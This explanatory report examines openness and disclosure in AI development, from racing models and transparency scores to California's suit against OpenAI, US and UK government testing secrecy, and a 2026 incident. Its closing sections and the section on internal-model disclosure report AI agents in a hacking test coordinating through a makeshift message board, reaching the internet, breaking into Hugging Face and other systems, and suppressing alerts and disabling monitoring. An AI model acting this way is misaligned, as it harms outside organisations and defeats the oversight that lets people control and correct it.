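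In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separately considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people could use the technology. He thought that sharing safety techniques and goals would plausibly remain beneficial in the long term.

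Bostrom was more worried about openness in source code, science and possibly capabilities. If the leading developer is a year ahead, it can spend up to a year on safety without losing its place. If openness helps rivals close the gap to a month, the leader can spend only a month. Openness could therefore produce a close race just as AI becomes most dangerous, where any developer that stops to be careful loses. Bostrom added that whether openness is desirable may depend on whose interests count, because people alive today gain more from fast progress than future generations do, who mainly need the transition to advanced AI to go well.

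A related model supports secrecy about capabilities in particular. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modeled teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. In their model, the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Teams that know they are nearly level have a strong reason to give up safety, whereas a team that doesn't know where it stands can't adjust its caution to how close the race is.

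Secrecy has also made races worse in the past. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful, but by then the United States had expanded its own missile programme. The officials had assumed the worst of a silent party, as the buyers do in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, but in this case the assumption was wrong.

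A company can also reveal a secret by going quiet about it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. If an AI company has always published its models' scores in some field and suddenly stops, an attentive rival may draw a similar conclusion.

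Another reply to the security argument is that it concerns publication, and a company can inform an authority without informing the public. This helps only if the authority can keep the information secret, which was already a worry with the American reporting rule proposed in 2024. It therefore matters a lot how much detail the authority needs. To warn hospitals and power companies, it has to know that a model can break into common systems and roughly when others will have a similar one. It does not need the weights, the training method or the list of flaws the model has found.

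## What do AI companies disclose, and what do they leave out?

The leading AI companies publish long reports about the models they sell, but much less about models that only their staff use. They also mostly decide for themselves which failures the public hears about.

### Scoring what companies publish

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how open developers are about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models on which people build many products. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover what went into the model (such as data and compute), the model itself (such as its capabilities and risks), and what happens after release.

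*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the Index, scored 13 companies on transparency. The researchers asked each company for a report on its own practices. Seven sent one, and the researchers gathered information themselves on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

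The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell in 2025, partly because the method changed each year. In 2023 the researchers used only public information. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers changed the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to meet. They also scored xAI and Midjourney for the first time, which lowered the average.

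Still, some of the decline is real. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much compute and energy it used to train its model and how much carbon the training emitted. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, even though it had one of the three highest scores that year. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six or fewer.

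Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models. Without the compute figures, outsiders have to estimate whether a model is above a legal compute threshold. Most companies publish test results, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test questions. A model that saw the questions in training may score well without having the skill being tested.

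A company can publish a model's weights and still disclose little else. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged only 30.

The Index is a poor guide to whether an authority would notice a danger. Every indicator counts equally, so a company can make up for saying little about risks by saying more about its energy use. Companies earn points for disclosing information, and nobody checks most of it against what they do. The Index also scores each company on its flagship model, so a company could score well while running a stronger model that outsiders don't know about.

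Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies most likely to have such a model, scored in the middle. All five belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one.

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model, usually at release. It typically describes how the model performed on capability tests, whether it could help someone cause serious harm, and which safeguards the developer added. Some cards also describe how the company used the model internally.

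The card comes late because companies usually publish it when they release the model. If the developer of the imaginary model Kestrel releases it, the card would appear about six months after staff began to rely on the model. If the developer never releases Kestrel, it may never publish a card. Companies sometimes publish earlier. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed detailed test results and a large jump in cyber skill for its Mythos model before releasing it.

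Charnock and colleagues point out that a card about one model may also leave out internal work with no direct link to the model on sale, such as ongoing AI research or testing of other models.

A risk report assesses the danger from a company's models and how it uses them, so it can cover models that are not on sale. But the public version may omit important information. METR thought Anthropic's published report of August 2026 understated how fast the company's research was accelerating, so readers would have had too little sense of how soon its risk assessment might be out of date.

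### A checklist for internal models

Charnock and colleagues drew up four categories of questions that developers should answer about the models they use internally. They cite public statements by Anthropic and OpenAI as evidence that companies can answer some of these questions safely. The table gives one such statement for each category. Two concern alignment, which is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Misalignment is a departure from what the developer intends.

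| Category | What the checklist asks, among other things | A published statement | What a regulator might ask next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones, and what share of computing power do they use? | Anthropic: staff using Mythos Preview became four times as productive on average | What can the model do without a skilled person guiding it? |
| Usage | Which tasks do the models do, and how long do they work without steering? | OpenAI: researchers used its coding agent Codex to monitor and debug training runs for new versions of Codex | Could Codex change a training run without approval? |
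| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards exist, and has anyone tried to defeat them? | OpenAI: an account of how it monitors internal coding agents for misalignment | Does the same monitoring cover agents in training and security tests? |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses are banned, and what happens after an incident? | Anthropic: a 24-hour period of alignment stress tests before wide internal use of Mythos Preview | What result would have stopped the rollout? |

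After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). So a company may accurately describe how it monitors one group of agents and still reveal little about how it monitors the others. Monitoring can also fail where it exists. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

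Charnock and colleagues accept that answering every question would burden companies, so they pick out four that they think bring a large benefit with little burden. Developers would explain how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards protect internal use, and which worrying behaviours they look for and how they would respond to them. They would also disclose what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

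They suggest a separate report on internal use every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. Kestrel's developer would then have to publish a report by early May. The public version could be a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details in confidence. A company might still dislike the arrangement, because a regulator who reads the details may find its practices inadequate.

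A duty to publish could also discourage companies from looking closely at their own practices, for the same reason that a duty to disclose test results can discourage testing. Charnock and colleagues mention another drawback, which is that a company might use a rival's weaker practices to argue that its own are good enough.

The hardest problem is checking companies' answers. In one test of how much an outsider can find with real access, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. He found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic didn't know about and so could not have reported in a questionnaire.

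Charnock and colleagues nevertheless think that companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because their written statements can be held against them later. California is now trying to do roughly that to OpenAI. But the state began its investigation only after the attack on Hugging Face, so the written record did not prompt anyone to check in time.

### What OpenAI reports voluntarily

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. They included the file uploads and the messages between supposedly isolated environments mentioned earlier. Later that month the company said its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas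 OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* links that disclosure to a wider review of the behaviour of OpenAI's models.

OpenAI has also created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals, its spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press. Disclosure under such a scheme is voluntary, so the company decides what counts as an incident and what to publish about it. The public also won't hear about events that staff don't notice or don't recognise as misaligned behaviour.

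An event can be left out at any of these points without anyone acting in bad faith. Staff may miss it, as happened with the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI says it learned about from the victim.

Companies' reports are also hard to compare. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems broke into places they should not have. The companies share no definition of what to count, so one that publishes a long list of incidents may just be looking harder. A company that publishes nothing can appear safer than OpenAI, regardless of what its agents do.

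### California's suit: 27 incidents or more than 80

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, partly over what it had not disclosed. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, by the state's count, OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 such incidents when the suit was filed.

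If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had published about a third of the incidents it knew of. The larger figure comes from the company's own reports to investigators and is not a count of successful attacks. An agent that briefly reached a website during a test might count as much as one that broke into another company. The two totals don't show whether the unpublished incidents are trivial, OpenAI is still investigating them, or it has kept quiet about serious ones.

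A list of each incident's date, affected systems and consequences would help settle the matter. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, in late September, about seven weeks before it sued. The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI's answers consisted of a little public information, blog posts that the state calls "self-serving", and a few dozen partly redacted messages that described some of the incidents to outsiders in general terms.

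OpenAI disputes this account. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with misaligned behaviour since the Hugging Face attack. He cited technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and the new framework as evidence. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. He also said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found. He does not explain the difference between 27 and 80 in his published statements.

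No court has ruled on any of these claims. From outside, a refusal to answer can look the same as a slow or partial answer, and so far the public has mainly the state's description of what OpenAI handed over. If the case goes ahead, both sides would normally have to exchange relevant documents before trial. That could produce the list that the subpoenas did not, though much of it might stay confidential.

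The suit relies on two general areas of law far older than California's frontier-model rules. The state argues under the Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about safety, for instance by promising secure test environments and constant oversight. It also argues that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. Neither argument depends on whether OpenAI ever released the models, so the suit avoids the uncertainty about internal use that weakens most AI law.

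The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as one. The penalties are probably less important than the state's requests that OpenAI be ordered to change how it tests its models and that it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

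The case could make other companies more or less open. NPR reports that California drew partly on OpenAI's disclosures, so a cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that voluntary reports help the other side in a lawsuit. But the state also criticizes OpenAI for what it left out, and a company that reported every incident would avoid that accusation. Much may depend on whether the court counts OpenAI's disclosures in the company's favour.

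An official used a subpoena and apparently learned of some 50 incidents that neither journalists nor researchers had counted, but he learned very little about what happened in them.

### What employees can add

Employees can tell an authority which incidents are missing from a company's public list and what the internal records about them are called. The authority can then demand a particular document, which is harder to deflect than a general request for information. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI has published a policy on how employees can raise concerns, but the policy does not show how managers treat those who use it.

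In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be worth far more than their salaries. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. The company then released former employees from the promise.

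The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An engineer who reported a dangerous but lawful experiment therefore had little protection.

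The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
- Employees could raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would support a culture in which staff can criticise risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
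- Companies would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the most contentious. Employees could be wrong about a danger or reveal something that helps an attacker. But a company that controls every channel for reporting dangers can ignore the reports.

California's SB 53 addresses part of the letter's main complaint, because it protects some reports about dangers that break no law. Companies may not prevent employees with a role in managing the risk of critical safety incidents from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not create a similar right to go to the press.

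A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When a Kestrel agent copied internal files to a public website, no harm on that scale was obviously at stake. An employee who considered it a warning sign would have to explain how the same fault could lead to a catastrophe, or show that the company had broken SB 53.

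SB 53's special protections leave out most of the people who might see something wrong. They exclude contractors, the staff of outside evaluators, and engineers without safety duties. They also exclude employees of a hedge fund that runs someone else's model on its own servers, since the law is aimed at developers. California's general whistleblower law fills some of the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government. That would cover an engineer who thinks an agent has illegally broken into another company's network, but probably not one who has only noticed that Kestrel is getting better at hiding its actions.

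Employees also differ in how much they can add to what companies disclose. In its complaint against OpenAI, California quotes current and former staff who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a warning may persuade an official to investigate, but it is a forecast. The official could start the investigation with a single incident number and the name of the engineer who wrote the incident report.

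## Why do governments also keep AI capabilities out of public view?

Government testers sometimes learn things about a model that its developer tells nobody else, but they may not share them. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main American body that tests AI models, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. A month later the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

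### The American testing centre

CAISI began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has no legal power over AI companies, so it tests what they agree to show it. It made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified environments.

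Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from the centre's name in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He wanted the centre to strengthen American companies and look for threats in foreign AI. It kept the task of leading unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and as a civilian body it could share its findings.

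The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's total at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year government loan. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told a House committee that the centre needed more money because the experts it wants can easily earn more at private companies. The committee had already approved a bill that would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million.

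It also lost two directors within about four months. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* story republished by Hindustan Times. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The director of NIST has run the centre since then, alongside his main job.

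The order to stop publishing came in June, about a week after President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary testing before release. People familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wanted publication halted while they implemented the executive order. The White House also had the centre take down its announcement of the May agreements. Some officials suspected that Cairncross wanted more control over testing. A White House spokeswoman said the entire administration was working closely together.

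During the halt, the centre and its British counterpart did publish their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, in July. But the halt has lasted longer than the stated reason might suggest. Officials reportedly finished the testing framework that the order required by 1 August, but in November the centre was still not publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

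Members of both parties have objected. In a U.S. Senate letter of 26 June 2026, the Republican Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible, because outside researchers build on its findings. In August Congressman Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the directors' departures, the missing announcement and the halt. He also asked why the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's own AI plan told it to study.

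In October the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told officials to call AI "super intelligence". CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could now change or soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

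The government says poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Events earlier in the year support this. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Commerce Department restricted them in June. Transformer concludes that these tests had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders fought over. The advisers might listen to testers who work near them, and the testers might also get a larger budget. But this would improve only what the White House knows, and hospitals, state officials and researchers would gain nothing unless the centre also published its findings.

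### What the British institute publishes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish. The figures below come from Transformer and the Associated Press, except for the British funding in dollars, which is estimated from their ratios.

| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Funding per year | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | Roughly $80–90 million |
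| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than three times CAISSI's |
| Power to compel companies | None | None |
| Public results | Mostly halted since June 2026 | Regular, without sensitive details |
| Tie to the head of government | Informal reporting to a White House office | Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister |

AISI's published work includes the comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber attacks described earlier. Developers also publish some of its findings. Transformer notes that the reports on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found but none from CAISI. The American testers may still have found some and told the companies privately.

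When AISI set out its approach in 2024, it said it would keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It also said it would publish only a selection of results, without proprietary or security-sensitive information. Its first large set of results, in May 2024, covered five models identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The results showed that some leading models could answer expert-level questions about chemistry and biology, but not which companies had made them. AISI also depends on developers for access to closed models, so its publications don't show how many unreleased models exist.

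### Five possible motives

Public statements and court documents establish some of the reasons governments are secretive about AI. Others are plausible but inferred from what officials stand to gain or lose.

Governments also keep AI capabilities secret for **national security**, a motive officials have put in writing. The June order sets up a "classified benchmarking process" to measure how well models can carry out cyber attacks. It lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

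The rules for these reviews are secret too. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in September to obtain the framework, its legal basis and the names of the participants. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the official list:

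- a seven-page framework, dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft of an executive order, which the government cites as the record on legal authority
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

Officials claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal advice. But they also withhold material that isn't classified. A White House spokesperson said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

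The government's dependence on AI companies is documented, and it may discourage disclosure, though that effect is an inference. The administration's 2025 AI plan told agencies to give frontier models to all employees whose work could benefit, according to MeriTalk's *Fed Chief AI Officers Council Emerges as Key Action Plan Coordinator*. The Pentagon also has contracts with four developers. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that a government that declines to regulate these companies is at their mercy because it still needs them.

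The events of 2026 do not fit well with the idea that governments keep AI capabilities out of view to protect their relationships with suppliers. Officials might want to avoid embarrassing a supplier, and testers who depend on voluntary access might worry that a harsh report would end it. But that year the administration restricted Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI urged officials to preserve CAISI's role. At least one large supplier therefore wanted a stronger testing centre than the White House did.

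Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow the launch of new models. These statements show an economic motive for light regulation, but they don't establish that officials hide findings to protect investment.

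California has a particularly large financial stake in AI. AI-related companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about 90% of all US venture capital, according to an August study cited by the Los Angeles Times. Half of the money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The investment helped turn a state deficit of several billion dollars into a projected surplus. California sued OpenAI despite this stake, and there is no evidence that the money changed any official decision.

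A government competing with another state has reason to hide its best AI capabilities from its rival. Officials say they want to stay ahead of China, and MeriTalk quotes Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, as saying the goal is to "continue to win" responsibly. In his letter, Budd accepts that adversaries may try to steal American technology.

But rivalry with China is also a reason to publish. Public tests of Chinese models can warn companies away from insecure ones, yet CAISI stopped reporting on one aspect of those models. Five Democratic senators argued in August that unpredictable, unexplained restrictions on American models push customers towards Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Competition therefore explains secrecy about the most advanced American capabilities better than it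 explains a general halt to publication.

Governments may also keep AI capabilities out of public view to avoid blame. This motive is inferred, because no public document shows that American officials have hidden an AI risk to protect themselves. The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters notice losses more than gains, so politicians care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit. If CAISI reports that a model can break into hospital networks and an attack follows, people will ask why the government did nothing, even though the centre has no power to stop a release.

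An older case shows how hard it is to tell this motive from a real security concern. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia, killing nine men. When three widows sued, the Air Force refused to hand over the accident report because the aircraft had carried secret equipment. The Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described maintenance failures and contained little about the equipment. An appeals court still rejected a fraud claim in 2005, because officials could have believed that even ordinary details about the bomber would help an enemy.

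Fear of blame can also make officials speak up, because an agency that has published a warning can later say it did its part.

### What the law lets governments leave out

Most government secrecy about AI is lawful, because the main transparency rules exempt it. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity", so it covers a private contractor as well as a ministry. If a police force later uses the same system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. Article 2(3) mentions systems but not models, which suggests that a developer selling a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties for that model even if armies also buy it.

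The Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems, but systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Under the Act, even the Commission gets no information about purely military systems.

In the United States, a December 2020 executive order required federal agencies to list their "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of AI. Under budget office guidance from April 2025, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to list individual uses. The omitted systems include some with the most serious consequences, such as tools that help choose military targets.

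Freedom-of-information laws protect company secrets as well as official ones. Exemption 4 of the American law covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency gets from outside. To withhold such commercial information, agencies once had to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped that requirement for information that its owner customarily keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Test results from an unreleased model could easily qualify. The government used this exemption for the emails about trusted partners, saying that the names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

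British law is somewhat more open on this point, because an authority must weigh the public interest in disclosure before withholding information to protect commercial interests. But information from the intelligence agencies is absolutely exempt. That exemption may cover some of AISI's joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

Companies voluntarily give governments models without safeguards. They would probably give fewer if these exemptions didn't exist, because a competitor could request the test results a month later.

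### Public registers and their gaps

The registers have been incomplete even for uses that no exemption covers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed the American inventories in December 2023. Twenty of the 23 agencies it examined listed a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. Five of the 20 gave complete information for every use, and the other 15 had gaps or errors in their inventories. The auditors left out the Pentagon because it was exempt from the inventory requirement.

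A second audit, in February 2024, examined how the Department of Homeland Security used AI for cybersecurity. The department had listed two such uses, but one wasn't AI. Its staff reviewed entries before publishing them but didn't check whether each was AI. Mistakes of this kind seem more like carelessness than an attempt to hide anything.

It can also be hard to find out which officials to ask. The Biden administration published a list of the officials in charge of AI at each agency, but by August 2025 that list was no longer public. FedScoop made its own inquiries and identified 17 of the roughly two dozen officials in *Here are the agency officials leading AI deployment under Trump*. The Justice and Interior departments declined to name theirs.

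The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has public bodies describe tools that significantly influence decisions about people or deal directly with the public. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. That November, the *Guardian* found that no department had registered a system since the requirement began. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025.

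The National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies and reported in March 2024 that 37% of them, or about 32, already used AI, most with only one or two uses each. Comparing these figures with the 33 records doesn't show how complete the records are. Some AI uses, such as a tool for sorting internal files, don't need a record, and the standard also covers simple algorithms that aren't AI. National security and commercial confidentiality can also justify omissions.

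Even complete registers would contain little information about what AI models can do. A department might truthfully record that it uses a model to summarise letters without mentioning that the same model can find and exploit software flaws.

### When is official secrecy justified?

Some secrecy makes tests more accurate, since developers could otherwise train models on the NSA's questions or aim for a score just below the level that counts as dangerous. Officials can also argue, as companies do, that secrecy protects security, because a published list of the software that a model can break into would help criminals.

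The Associated Press compares AI testing with American car safety, where government researchers crash cars and publish the results. The comparison supports publishing a verdict on each AI model, but publishing the details of the tests is riskier for AI than for cars, because details of a successful cyber attack can help someone repeat it.

But secrecy can also keep a warning from the people who need to act on it. Suppose CAISSI finds that Kestrel, the imaginary model, can break into a common hospital records system, and the NSA classifies the result. The hospital's technicians and most state emergency planners have no security clearance. Somebody has to write a version they are allowed to read, and get approval to send it, before the model or a similar one reaches attackers. The 9/11 Commission found that excessive classification had made it harder for American agencies to share information,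 even with each other.

Classified results are also harder to correct. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, points out that a test which checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way. Outside researchers can find such a weakness only if the test is published.

A government can keep the dangerous details secret and still publish a good deal. In their U.S. Senate letter, for example, the five senators requested an unclassified answer about restrictions on advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary. In the Protect Democracy case, officials said they could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release. That claim is easier to accept for the names of companies with early access than for the seven pages of the framework. The framework may contain thresholds that should stay secret. That would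 justify blacking out some lines, but hardly withholding the whole description of how the government reviews a model.

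## How did the AI incidents of 2026 come to light?

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into computer systems they had no permission to use. As far as the public record shows, no regulator discovered any of these incidents by using its legal powers. Developers found most of them, often months later. The best documented incident is the July attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

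### Warning signs inside OpenAI

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model. OpenAI never intended to release that model, and only a few of its staff used it.

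In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent that was missing a file left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied them with software. Others found the note and added their own, and the server became an unofficial message board. By 26 May, agents had used it to help each other reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this at about that time, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

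On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. On 5 July OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access to the server. The company took it offline and began repairs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

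Responders saw the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. An official who questioned those leaders on 6 July might have received an honest answer that left out the most important fact.

The delay also affected the research model. OpenAI began training it on 11 June, when the model could still read messages that earlier agents had left (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

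According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some could have prompted an earlier response. The signs were probably harder to interpret at the time, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, and an alert can look like the test working as planned.

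### Two companies investigating the same attack

The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and remained active until 13 July. The company's monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion, and staff shut the attackers out. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already told law enforcement. It knew that an AI system had run the whole attack, but not whose system it was or whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

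Hugging Face later changed its alarms so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. It was still unusually well equipped. Its AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would normally take days. The company had to use an open-weight model because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. A hospital or small firm might have missed the intrusion, or noticed it without realising that AI was involved.

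OpenAI first responded to the news as a customer, asking Hugging Face on 17 July whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about a different problem, in which agents were breaking into the company's own research infrastructure. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert.

On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found login details for Hugging Face among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins after the attack, and its evidence included the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI then realised that both companies were probably investigating the same attack, and told the public the next day.

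OpenAI discovered its own role partly by luck. If the agents had left its network alone after 13 July, there might have been no alert on 19 July. Hugging Face had the server's name and might have traced the attack eventually, but no one can tell how long that would have taken.

The public learned the story in stages. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on its own network, but Hugging Face had itself discovered the attack on its systems. On 28 July OpenAI added that agents had used accounts on four other services. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August. That was 71 days after agents had used it to get online.

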